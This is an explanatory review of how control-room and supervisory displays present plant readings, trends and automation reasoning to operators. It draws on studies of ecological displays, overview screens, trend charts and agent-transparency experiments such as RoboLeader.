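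The guidance on accelerator displays recommends that each chart contain only the data needed for a decision, but it reasonably accepts that running an accelerator may require full screens with many functions always available. It cites no research yet for the two-level hierarchy and asks designers to test it with operators. Readers should be equally cautious about a vendor's claim that grey screens make operators faster. A redesign often changes the colours, layout, alarms and training together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them helped.

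### Showing how the readings are related

A designer who shows only a few values has to know in advance which ones will matter, which is impossible for unforeseen faults. Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente set out in 1989, starts from this problem. Vargas explains that its main purpose is to help operators deal with new situations for which designers could not write a procedure. The display therefore has to show what the plant can and cannot physically do, so that operators can work out how to respond.

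The designers first analyse the plant at five levels. For a refinery's cooling system, the analysis might look like this:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why does it exist? | To keep a reactor at a safe temperature |
| Abstract function | How do mass and energy flow? | Water carries heat away from the reactor |
| Generalised function | Which general processes achieve this? | Pumping and heat exchange |
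| Physical function | Which equipment does the work? | Pump A, running at 80% |
| Physical form | Where is it and what does it look like? | The blue pump beside the north wall |

The designers then turn the results into a display that supports three kinds of behaviour. For practised, almost automatic actions, operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see. For familiar situations, the display should always show each physical constraint in the same visual form, so that operators can recognise a state and apply a known rule. For unfamiliar situations, the display should show the plant's structure to help operators reason.

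A tank gives a simple example of a constraint. Liquid that flows in and doesn't flow out must stay in the tank, so

*A* × (rise in level per minute) = inflow − outflow,

where *A* is the area of the tank's base. Say that the base is 2 square metres and that 0.10 cubic metres flow in every minute. The outlet valve reads open, and from its position the computer estimates that 0.10 cubic metres flow out. An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. Equal flows make the line vertical, and the level should then stay still.

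Suppose the level is rising by 5 centimetres a minute. The liquid collecting in the tank is

2 m² × 0.05 m per min = 0.10 m³ per min,

which is the entire inflow. Nothing is leaving, and the valve reading must be false if the other two readings are right. The operator can see the contradiction between a vertical line and a rising level long before the tank is full. The operators at Milford Haven had no such picture.

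A conventional screen could show the same inflow, valve position and level as three numbers, but the operator would have to think of comparing them and do the arithmetic during an emergency.

Information-rich design puts a lot of data on one screen in compact graphical forms. Like high-performance displays, it uses muted colours, and Hill and colleagues credit the idea of the dull screen to a 2004 paper on information-rich design by Braseth, Veland and Welch. The two approaches differ on whether to show normal values at all.

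### How several readings become one shape

A configural display arranges separate readings into a single shape. The shape is regular when the system is healthy. A fault distorts it, and the kind of distortion can indicate the cause.

Take a pump that sends cooling water to a reactor. The designer chooses four readings that change together when something goes wrong: the flow, the pressure after the pump, the current drawn by the motor and the temperature of the reactor. They have different units, so the computer first converts each to a common scale:

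length = 50 + 50 × (reading − expected value) ÷ allowed deviation.

The computer draws four arms from a central point, with flow pointing up, pressure right, current down and temperature left, and joins their ends. Each arm has a length of 50 when its reading is at the expected value, 100 at the upper limit and 0 at the lower limit. If every reading is as expected, the result is a square standing on one corner.

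Here are two faults with invented readings:

| Reading | Expected | Allowed deviation | Outlet partly blocked | Worn pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (up) | 100 L/min | 40 | 80, length 25 | 80, length 25 |
| Pressure (right) | 4.0 bar | 1.0 | 4.6, length 80 | 3.4, length 20 |
| Current (down) | 20 A | 5 | 18, length 30 | 18, length 30 |
| Temperature (left) | 60 °C | 10 | 64, length 70 | 64, length 70 |

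When the outlet is blocked, water backs up and the pressure rises. The square becomes wide and flat, 150 units across and 55 high. A worn pump cannot build pressure, so the right-hand arm shrinks and the shape leans to the left. In both cases, no reading has reached its limit, so there has been no alarm. An operator who knows the two shapes can still see that something is wrong and tell whether to check the pipe or the pump.

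The shape is reliable only when the expected values are correct. If the operator slows the pump to half speed and the expected flow is still 100 litres a minute, the square collapses although the pump is healthy. A sensor that has frozen at its normal value can hide a fault, because its arm stays the same length even when the real value changes. New operators also have to learn what the shapes mean, and all operators need the numbers nearby when they have to know how hot the reactor is.

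### Ecological displays compared with conventional ones

Reising and Sanderson (2002) developed an ecological interface for a pasteurisation process. According to Vargas, people diagnosed faults significantly better with it than with a conventional interface. Some participants found parts of the ecological interface difficult at first but became proficient with them and even came to prefer them. A very short test could therefore underestimate such a display.

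Ecological displays should do best on diagnosis, because the operator has to work out how several readings fit together. The result is weaker evidence of how quickly an operator would notice a single high temperature. If the ecological interface included measurements that the conventional one lacked, part of the benefit could have come from the extra data rather than how it was presented.

Vargas cites a second comparison, by Sharp and Helmicki (1998), of displays for newborn intensive care. Vargas reports that 15 of the 16 participants made better diagnoses with the existing display, but then presents the result as a success for the ecological one. One of these statements must be wrong, so this account is not evidence for either display.

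### Three overview displays and 48 operators

Vargas tested three overview displays on 48 operators from a Sasol plant in South Africa, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Companies in the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, had designed the displays from the same analysis of a crude oil plant.

The Calm Water display treats the gauges as points on a flat sheet seen from the edge, which appears as a straight line when everything is normal. A high reading makes a peak, a low one makes a valley, and a yellow or red tag names the gauge. The display turns many readings into one shape, much like the pump display, but each peak belongs to a single gauge and the shape does not show how the readings affect each other.

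The Heat Map shows each gauge as a coloured box with a strip showing its last six minutes. Grey means normal, red means too high and blue means too low, with darker shades for larger deviations. The Visual Thesaurus looks more like a traditional control panel. It uses different shapes for level, temperature, flow and pressure gauges, and puts a coloured outline around any gauge that deviates.

Sixteen operators used each display. The screen above always showed a schematic of the plant, and a third screen had an unrelated monitoring task. Each scenario lasted about nine minutes and had between 24 and 47 deviations. The operators had to click the button for the correct gauge before the gauge returned to normal. Twice in each scenario, the screens went blank and the operators answered eight questions about the plant.

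| Average | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations detected | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
| Score on the other monitoring task | 58 | 44 | 52 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Questions correct, first scenario | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| Questions correct, second scenario | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Operators detected significantly more deviations with Calm Water than with the Heat Map or the Visual Thesaurus, and they were significantly slower with the Visual Thesaurus. On the other monitoring task, the Calm Water group did significantly better than the Heat Map group. The thesis's abstract says that workload was highest with the Visual Thesaurus, but the displays did not differ significantly in workload.

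Even the best group missed about two thirds of the deviations, probably partly because of the pace. The scenarios had 160 to 313 deviations an hour, while an earlier study that Vargas cites found about 3 abnormal situations in a normal hour and 53 during an upset. Vargas estimates that detection would rise to 60–80% at a realistic pace, but did not test this.

The result is hard to interpret mainly because only the Calm Water display had all its buttons at the top and turned a button's label bold when its gauge deviated. Operators could have ignored the water and watched for bold text. Vargas thinks this unlikely, because it should have left them knowing less about the plant, and the groups' overall scores on the questions did not differ significantly. In the first scenario, however, the Calm Water group got only 23% right, far fewer than the others, as one would expect if they were watching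 the buttons.

Their score then rose by 21 points in the second scenario. Vargas singles out the Visual Thesaurus for its improvement, but the group using it gained only nine points. The questions may also have been a poor measure. The example in the thesis is true-or-false, and if the others were similar, people who guessed every answer would have outscored all three groups.

An eye tracker could have shown whether operators looked at the waves, the buttons or the schematic drawing, but its data were unusable. The colours may also have caused trouble because, by Vargas's description, blue meant too high on the schematic drawing and too low on the Heat Map just below it.

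The study is still useful for separating the effects of density and organisation. The three displays covered the same five areas of the plant and generally contained the same information, so the differences in detection probably came from how each display presented it. The exception was the Heat Map, which also showed a six-minute history. No scenario required operators to use this history, so the experiment could reveal the drawbacks of the extra data but not its benefits.

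## Choosing which charts to show and when

A history of past readings, such as the one on Vargas's Heat Map, takes up space and attention, so a designer has to know how much it helps and which readings need one.

### What a chart adds to a number

A trend chart plots one or more measured values over time. Suppose a tank is 70% full and has to stay below 90%. The number 70% looks comfortable. A chart of the last ten minutes shows that the level has climbed steadily from 50%, which is two percentage points a minute, so the time left is

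(90% − 70%) ÷ 2% per min = 10 min.

A numeric display reads 70% whether a tank's level is rising or has not moved all day. A tank holding steady at 85% has a worse number but needs less attention than one that is at 70% and rising. In terms of situation awareness, the number helps the operator perceive the current level, while a chart of the level over time helps the operator project where it will be.

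The shape of the line matters too. If the rise speeds up by 0.2 points a minute every minute, the level after *t* minutes is

70 + 2*t* + 0.1*t*²,

which reaches 90% after about 7.3 minutes. An operator who sees the line bending upwards knows that ten minutes is too optimistic.

A chart has to cover enough time to give a reliable slope. If each level reading can be off by half a point in either direction, two readings a minute apart could show a rise of 1 to 3 points, which puts the time left between 7 and 20 minutes. Readings ten minutes apart narrow the estimate to between 9.5 and 10.5 minutes. But when the chart covers a longer period, it takes longer to show a change in the rate.

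Charts also keep brief events visible. A five-second gust leaves a spike on a ten-minute wind chart long after the wind has dropped, so an operator who was looking elsewhere can still see it, though perhaps too late to respond.

Judging a rate from a slope still takes some effort. *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) tested charts that showed the rate explicitly, as a number or as a line shape. University students controlling a simulated process tended to do better with this information, and the line shape helped most. Because the rate was added to a chart, the experiment doesn't show whether a small rate indicator could replace the chart.

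Operators who lack charts sometimes make their own. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) describes nuclear plant operators who printed out their screens and wrote later values on the printouts. It also describes drone operators who said they noted starting values to compare with current ones.

### Always visible, on request or automatic

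A large plant has far more readings than its screens can show as charts. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed set of charts always visible. Operators learn where each one is and can check it without touching a control. However, the charts clutter the display and may take longer to scan than numbers. If looking at a chart takes 1.5 seconds, rather than the half second assumed for a number, checking 32 charts takes 48 seconds, compared with 16 for 32 numbers. Smallman and Cook describe experts who put miniature charts all over their plant diagrams, which made the diagrams harder to search. Showing only a few charts avoids this, but an unforeseen fault may then affect a reading that has no chart.

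Alternatively, the display can show charts only when the operator asks for them. This keeps the screen clear, but finding a chart takes effort, and the operator first needs a reason to look. The tank's 70% reading looks normal, so the operator may never open the chart that shows the problem.

The system can also bring up a chart when conditions change. For example, a rule might show the tank's level whenever it would reach its limit within 15 minutes at the current rate. If the limit is 90% and the level is rising two points a minute, the chart would appear at 60%. The operator doesn't have to suspect a problem or look for the chart, but depends on the rule. The system may choose the wrong chart or one that shows too little, such as the tank's level without the flow through the outlet valve that has stuck.

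Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that finding a chart by hand takes 15 seconds and reading it takes 2, or 17 seconds in all. The system brings up the right chart nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the operator spends 10 seconds on the wrong chart before starting to search, for a total of 27 seconds. The average is

0.9 × 2 s + 0.1 × 27 s = 4.5 s.

Automatic charts are nearly four times as fast on average, but they slow the operator down when the system has misjudged the situation. These cases are probably the unusual faults, where the operator's judgement matters most. The estimate also assumes that the operator notices when a chart is wrong, but an operator who accepts a wrong chart may not search at all.

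### The work of finding a screen

Besides running the plant, operators have to search for display pages, move windows and set up their workstations. Engineers call this work interface management, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) examines how it affects an operator's main job. Every gauge on the old wall panels had a permanent place, but a computerised control room may have thousands of display pages and only a few monitors to show them on. Researchers call this the keyhole effect, because the operator sees a small part of the plant at a time and has to remember what else there is and how to get to it.

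According to the research, having to find the right screen can harm performance in two ways. First, searching takes attention from the plant. If an operator spends 40 seconds going through four screens to find a pump's chart, the level in the example tank rises by 1.3 points while nobody is watching it. Second, busy operators give interface management low priority and often skip it, so they make decisions without information that the system could have given them.

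Operators were also reluctant to look for screens even when they weren't busy. Some didn't know where the information was or how to set up a display, and many said their training in this was poor or absent. They often kept using the screens already in front of them instead of finding better ones. They preferred to arrange their displays once and leave them alone, although designers had expected them to rearrange the displays to suit each situation. In control rooms with both computer screens and old fixed panels, operators frequently chose the panels in difficult situations.

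Very few studies had tested these effects directly in complex workplaces. The researchers combined published work with expert interviews, visits to seven industrial facilities and two simulator studies. They also had a team of specialists assess a hypothetical control room that replaced conventional panels with computer screens. The team judged the change "likely to be potentially safety significant". But a "likely" answer to any one of seven questions was enough for that verdict, so the verdict establishes a plausible risk but doesn't measure its size.

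The findings support keeping charts in fixed positions rather than behind menus. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests adding monitors so that operators can keep an overview display and important trends permanently in view. It also suggests organising screens by task. Many plants organise screens by equipment, but a routine task often involves several pieces of equipment, and in bad cases the operator has to switch back and forth between the same screens.

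A denser screen can also reduce searching. Operators may find it crowded at first but come to like it and work well with it as they gain experience. Another suggestion is to combine automatic and on-request display. When an alarm sounds, an icon appears that the operator can select to open the relevant equipment screen. This saves the operator from searching and prevents the system from covering a chart that the operator is using.

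### Sixteen marine engineers and a pop-up box

Hiding less important readings behind a click seems like a good compromise between clutter and missing information. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tested this with 16 marine engineers who averaged about four years at sea. They monitored a simulated ship's engine room on a 14-inch display, as an onshore operator might for an uncrewed ship.

One version of the display initially showed only the readings rated important in earlier research for understanding each part of the engine. Clicking a part's name opened a box with its other readings. The other version showed all the readings at once. Every fault affected at least one reading that was visible in both versions without a click.

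Each engineer completed four scenarios of nine and a half minutes, two with each version. Every scenario contained two faults, each lasting two minutes. One pair of scenarios had a leaking air cooler and a leaking exhaust valve, and the other had a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter. The engineers had to name any abnormal reading aloud. The researchers also used SAGAT to test the engineers' situation awareness, with questions such as whether an air cooler was working adequately. The pump and filter faults were much harder to spot.

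| Measure | Easier pair of scenarios | Harder pair of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what the readings meant | No significant difference | Better with everything shown |
| Rating of how much attention the task demanded | No significant difference | Higher with the pop-up boxes |
| Response time | No significant difference | Faster for both faults with everything shown |
| Faults detected | No significant difference | More of both faults with everything shown |

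The researchers conclude from the easier scenarios that a simpler display with a few key readings can give operators enough understanding. This is promising but far from established, because a study of 16 people can easily miss a real difference, and the engineers detected each fault somewhat more often when the display showed everything.

The researchers blame the result in the harder scenarios mainly on the clicking. They had expected the engineers to open a box only when the visible readings were unclear, but most of them opened boxes continuously. The clicking gave them a second task and kept their attention near the mouse cursor. Focusing on one piece of information for so long that others are missed is called attentional tunnelling.

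Every engineer looked at the signs of each fault at least once while it was developing, so tunnelling is only part of the explanation. Some engineers showed change blindness, and the researchers distinguished two possible reasons for it, which they call comparison errors and encoding errors. In one scenario, the cooling-water pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar. An engineer who afterwards reported 2.1 had made a comparison error, remembering the old value but not noticing the change. An engineer who reported 1.8 or 2.2 had made an encoding error, remembering neither value.

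In the easier scenarios, the pop-up boxes led to fewer encoding errors but more comparison errors. The engineers seem to have learned individual values better but become worse at noticing when one changed. A trend chart could help with both problems, because the old value stays on the screen beside the new one. The researchers report that the engineers also missed more changes with the pop-up boxes in the harder scenarios, but the test statistic and significance level they give for this result are inconsistent.

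Another weakness of the comparison is that each scenario apparently used the same version of the display for everyone, so differences between scenarios, such as the order of the faults, could have affected the results. The study also tested only one way of reaching the hidden readings. Smaller type or a fixed side panel might have kept the important readings prominent with less clicking.

### Watching trends before an alarm

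Even a good chart is of little use if the operator looks at it only after an alarm. Smallman and Cook call this reactive monitoring, and it leaves the operator to find the cause under time pressure, often while more alarms arrive. In proactive monitoring, the operator decides beforehand which readings would reveal a problem and keeps testing an assumption such as "the process is stable". When a reading starts to deviate, the operator predicts where it is heading and acts before it becomes critical.

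Suppose the example tank has an alarm at 86%. With the level rising two points a minute, an operator who waits for the alarm has two minutes before the level reaches 90%, while one who notices the rise at 70% has ten minutes.

To make such monitoring easier, Smallman and Cook designed a small symbol called a Trendicon. A bar shows how far a reading is above or below normal, a triangle shows whether it is rising or falling, and a bold outline means that it is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the reading reaches an alarm state. The tank's symbol would have a bar above normal, an upward triangle and a bold outline, all in grey. This would give the operator a reason to look at the tank, which the number 70% does not. The operator can open the full chart from the symbol.

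They also sketched an overview display for someone supervising several military missions. Each mission has a row showing its current condition, the condition the system predicts, and any relevant circumstances. If a communications mission is becoming less resilient and the row shows that bad weather contributed to that estimate, the supervisor has a likely cause to check.

The designs draw on visits to an oil refinery and a chemical plant and on interviews with 27 experts on unmanned systems. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, asked these experts about their tasks and what they expected of future automation. They deliberately did not ask which displays the experts preferred, because their own experiments had shown that people judge displays poorly. People watching a live naval display were bad at noticing and reporting important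 changes after an interruption, and a tool that replayed what they had missed made them worse. Displays on which the computer had picked out the changes worked far better, but participants underestimated these displays' usefulness.

Those results support the general idea of having the computer extract changes, but they don't show that Trendicons work, and Smallman and Cook report no test of them. Emerson Process Management, an automation company, sponsored the work, and the Trendicon had a patent pending, so an independent comparison with ordinary trend charts would be valuable.

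Smallman and Cook acknowledge that proactive monitoring depends on choosing the right indicators. An operator who carefully watches the level of one tank may be slower to notice a leak in another tank than someone who watches nothing in particular. Plants therefore still need alarms for problems nobody thought to watch for.

### A display for a ship that suddenly needs help

Sometimes an operator has had no chance to follow the trends. A European project on unmanned ships planned for each operator to supervise about six ships on the open sea, monitoring each one for ten minutes an hour. If an alarm came from a ship after the operator had spent 50 minutes watching the others, the operator would know very little about that ship's current situation.

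In *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022), Porathe, who worked on the project's control centre, proposes a display for this moment. The system shows it automatically, always with the same layout, so that operators can learn in training where to look.

In Porathe's example, another ship is approaching from the left. Under the collision rules it should give way, but it shows no sign of doing so. An icon in the top left corner identifies the kind of problem by showing the other ship's type, its size and the side someone on board would see. A countdown shows that the automation will act in 36 seconds. A single symbol combines visibility, wind and current. A short text states the problem, the rule that applies and the automation's planned action, with an option to carry it out immediately. The display also includes a map, which could be replaced by a camera view or, if a machine has failed,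 a diagram of the machine.

The countdown shows the operator how long they have to think. If it reaches zero, the automation acts anyway, so the ship does not depend on a quick response or a working radio link. This makes sense only if the automation's action is safe. Porathe describes how the engines of the cruise ship Viking Sky shut down automatically in a storm off Norway in 2019 because their lubricating oil pressure was low. The ship needed only 30 to 40 minutes to cross an exposed stretch of sea, and Porathe suggests that perhaps the crew should have been able to keep the engines running, even at the risk of ruining them. A countdown would have helped the crew only if they could also have stopped the shutdown.

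The proposed display is an early sketch that Porathe had not yet tested. Like every automatic display, it shows nothing if the system doesn't detect a problem. If the system detects a problem but misinterprets it, the icon, the text and the planned action could all repeat the mistake, and the map or camera view would be the operator's best chance of discovering it.

### The smallest sufficient set of readings

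All these designs rely on someone's judgement about what the operator needs to see. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) formulate this choice mathematically. They treat each possible reading as a sensor and look for the smallest set that lets the operator work out the task-relevant part of the system's state and predict how it will change.

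Vinod and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves along a straight line and has a camera that turns independently. The operator must keep the robot above a minimum speed. The display can show any combination of four readings: position, speed, acceleration and the camera's heading. They define a user information index, Γ, as the number of independent quantities an operator can work out from the display.

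| Readings displayed | Γ | Enough for the speed task? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 (position, speed, acceleration) | Yes |
| Speed | 2 (speed, acceleration) | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | No |
| Position and camera heading | 4 | Yes |

An operator can work out speed from a chart of position, because speed is the rate at which position changes. Acceleration alone is not enough, because it shows how speed is changing but not what it was at the start. Similarly, the flows into and out of a tank show how fast the level is changing but not how full the tank is.

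If *S* is the set of displayed readings and *S*(task) the set that defines the task, the problem is to

minimise the number of readings in *S*,

subject to Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* together with *S*(task)) and Γ(*S*) ≥ *k*.

The equation means that adding the task's own readings to the display would give the operator no new information. *k* increases as the operator's trust in the automation falls, on the assumption that a distrustful operator wants to see more of what it is doing. In the robot example, *k* runs from 1 to 4. When *k* is 1 or 2, either position or speed alone is enough. When *k* is 3, only position is enough by itself. When *k* is 4, the smallest sufficient display shows position and camera heading, although heading is unrelated to speed.

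Vinod and colleagues also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators. The operator's task was to maintain the power flow to one point in the grid, and each possible reading was the electrical phase of one generator. Their results imply these numbers of readings:

| Operator's trust in the automation | Normal operation | Every other generator out of service |
|---|---|---|
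| High | 17 | 15 |
| Moderate | 22 | 17 |
| None | 54 | 28 |

With every other generator out of service, each reading also carries information about other parts of the network, so the operator needs fewer readings. In the last column, only the 15 is a guaranteed minimum. Some of these calculations took about 27 hours and others less than a second, so a control room wanting to change its display after a failure might have to work out the best sets in advance.

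The method relies on the assumption that an operator who sees a reading can also work out its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and combinations of these across several readings. A computer can do this easily, but a person who sees only the robot's position as a number would have to remember earlier positions and do the arithmetic. A trend chart of position would show speed as a slope, although judging acceleration from the bend in the line is much harder. The students in Yin and colleagues' experiment benefited from seeing a rate that they could in principle have read from the chart, so a good display may need readings that are mathematically redundant. Vinod and colleagues leave the presentation of the readings to other designers, and they did not test their displays on people.

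The method also assumes that the automation works correctly and that the designers have an accurate model of the system. Operators are most needed when one of these assumptions fails. For the tank, a level chart alone would be enough to keep the level below 90%. But if the level sensor froze at 70%, the chart would show a flat line that looked safe. Showing the inflow and outflow would expose the fault, as on the ecological display, but the method would leave them out because it looks for the smallest display that is enough for the task.

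The method's handling of trust raises a similar problem, because operators with high trust get the fewest readings. This suits automation that deserves the trust, but if the automation is faulty, an operator who trusts it too much loses readings that could have revealed the fault. Vinod and colleagues focus on operators who trust too little and say only that the method might be extended to those who trust too much.

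## When detail about the system's reasoning helps and when it harms

An operator who trusts faulty automation needs some way to discover the fault. Besides readings from the machine, a display can show the automation's reasoning. Suppose the software running four delivery drones proposes landing drone 3 at a depot before it finishes its delivery, and the operator must accept or reject the proposal. If the message is only "Divert drone 3", the operator must either trust the software or work out the answer alone. Adding "battery 34%, strong headwind" lets the operator check the software's reason for the diversion.

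Transparency here means how far a display shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that some researchers use the word for a property of the automation, and others for the operator's resulting understanding. Keeping the two meanings separate helps because a display can give a full explanation that the operator does not understand.

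### What, why and what next

Many experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. The model sets out what a display should show about the automation to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

| SAT level | What the display shows | Example for drone 3 |
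|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and trying to achieve | Diverting to the depot to land safely |
| 2 | Why | Battery at 34%, and the headwind is draining it faster than planned |
| 3 | What the system expects, and how sure it is | Should land with 9% left; 90% chance of arriving |

A display at a higher level normally includes the lower ones too, so "high transparency" usually means more to read.

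*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an earlier and broader framework by Lyons, in which the operator should also know what a robot is for and how it senses its surroundings. Lyons gives the example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's conclusions when the ground sensors are compromised.

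### Four premises and four kinds of harm

The case for showing a system's reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Operators need the reasoning to judge the advice.
2. Showing the reasoning produces understanding.
3. Reading it takes no attention that operators need elsewhere.
4. Operators who understand the reasoning reject wrong advice.

If all of these conditions hold, transparency should reduce complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. If any one fails, extra detail can be useless or harmful. Four kinds of harm are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

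| Harm | What happens | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The operator understands the explanation but misses something else while reading it | A rotor on drone 1 stops while the operator reads about drone 3 | Use fewer words or choose a better moment |
| Overload | There is more detail than the operator can work through before deciding | A list of 14 weighted factors, with ten seconds to respond | Show only the factors that decided the matter |
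| Ambiguity | The operator reads a detail but cannot tell what follows from it | "Wind report: 40 minutes old" | Show what the detail implies, or train operators to use it |
| False reassurance | The explanation makes wrong advice look sound | A careful range calculation that uses a battery reading stuck at 34% | Show an independent reading |

Shortening an explanation reduces distraction and overload but does little to prevent false reassurance. It can also make the explanation more ambiguous if it removes words the operator needs to understand a detail. Explanations the operator doesn't need for the task clutter the display.

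### A convoy and six wrong suggestions

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments showing that a few words can make a large difference. Each participant guided a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one drone and one uncrewed ground vehicle through a simulated city in three missions of about half an hour each. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a program called RoboLeader suggested a different route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, read messages and answered questions about the situation.

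RoboLeader made 18 suggestions in the three missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones using map icons that marked possible hazards and messages from a commander that confirmed hazards or reported that they had cleared.

Sixty people completed each experiment, 20 in each of three groups. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible improvised bomb. The third group saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In one experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the other, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered all the hazards, each weighted high, medium or low.

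| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6), hazards shown on current route | The same, hazards shown on both routes | Correct decisions (of 18), hazards shown on current route | The same, hazards shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 0.90 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 1.50 | 14.7 | 13.4 |

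When the map showed only the current route, displaying RoboLeader's reason for a suggestion cut the number of wrong suggestions participants accepted by about two thirds. A participant who saw that RoboLeader was avoiding a bomb could compare that reason with the commander's message that the bomb was gone. Adding the age of the report undid about 70% of the improvement. Both differences were statistically significant.

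The added item was only a label and a number, too short to take long to read. Participants who saw it reported, if anything, less time pressure and frustration than those who saw the reason alone. This counts against Wright and colleagues' remark that the extra detail began to overwhelm people. Their other explanation, that the number was ambiguous, fits better because they told participants what it meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of a bomb, for example, might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there.

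False reassurance may also have contributed. On a trust questionnaire scored from 12 to 84, the group that saw the age of the report gave RoboLeader the highest average rating, 61.6. The group that saw the reason alone gave the lowest, 54.4, but made the fewest mistakes. A designer who chose between these messages by trust rating would therefore have picked one with which people made more mistakes.

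The other experiment is evidence against simply giving operators less information. When the map showed hazards on both routes, people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, compared with 3.25 in six with the simpler map. The three groups no longer differed significantly. For people who saw the age of the report, wrong acceptances fell from 2.65 to 1.50. Wright and colleagues call this fall significant, but its *p*-value was 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.05. More information about the surroundings probably reduced the harm from the ambiguous detail, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest.

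With the fuller map, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but did not make more correct decisions overall, so they must also have rejected more of the correct suggestions. The averages imply that they rejected three or four of the 12 correct suggestions, compared with about one when the map showed only the current route.

Signal detection theory can separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Take a wrong suggestion as the signal and a rejection as the response. For the groups that saw no reasons,

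current route only: *d′* = *z*(46%) − *z*(7%) ≈ 1.4

both routes: *d′* = *z*(83%) − *z*(32%) ≈ 1.4.

By this estimate, the fuller map made people more willing to reject advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. With the simpler map, adding the reason raised *d′* from about 1.4 to 2.2, and adding the age of the report lowered it to 1.7. These values are rough because they come from group averages. The two experiments also used different people, and comparing hazards on two routes is harder than checking one. Average decision times rose from about 8 seconds to between 11 and 13.

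### Whether operators need the reasons

Operators can catch wrong advice without an explanation if the display gives them the relevant facts, as the people who saw hazards on both routes but no reasons for the advice did. An explanation is more useful when the operator cannot easily see those facts or cannot tell which of them the software used.

Explanations usually come with a recommendation, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated them in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. Each group saw either no additional information, a medium amount or a lot, and every participant worked both with and without a recommendation. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

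Recommendations made people's choices faster and more accurate. The additional information also made people faster, but it significantly improved their accuracy only when they also had a recommendation. However, recommendations made people worse at telling whether the information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examine information more closely when they don't have a recommendation.

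The combination that gave the best average results also led people to check the data less closely, which makes a faulty sensor harder to notice. The display should offer a recommendation if most errors come from people miscalculating. When bad data is the main cause, it may be safer to show the data before the recommendation, although the experiment did not test that order.

### Whether seeing a reason produces understanding

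Wright and colleagues measured comprehension separately by asking participants about the reasons for their choices. When the map showed only the current route, participants averaged 11.4 out of 18 without a reason, 13.2 with one and 11.2 with the reason and its age. These differences were not significant, and seeing reasons did not improve comprehension in the other experiment either. A reason clearly helped people reject wrong suggestions in the simpler task, so it may have directed them to the relevant hazard without improving their grasp of the whole situation. The questions may also have failed to measure what they learned.

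Other evidence is mixed. Of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, only one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness. Situation awareness improved when people saw the system's reasoning and predictions, but not when they also saw its uncertainty.

An explanation can also help some people understand but not others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment on attention control, the capacity to direct attention and process information. Participants received advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with no explanation, a medium one or a detailed one. Explanations helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not help those with lower attention control.

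Wright and colleagues found something similar when their map showed both routes. People with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions. People who scored as less complacent about automation on a questionnaire rejected more wrong suggestions than others did, but only when RoboLeader gave its reasons. Explanations can therefore improve average performance while only giving some operators more to read.

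### What reading costs

Reading an explanation takes time but can also save it. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a program recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the program's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

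As transparency increased, performance, trust and usability ratings rose, but workload and response time did not. This set-up suits explanations well because, when the software errs for lack of a fact, an operator who knows that fact can see that it is missing from the software's reasons.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that students used a system's advice more accurately, reported less workload and even decided faster when the display showed more of the system's reasoning. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, and the software's recommendation was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, the display also showed the environmental factors the software had used and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

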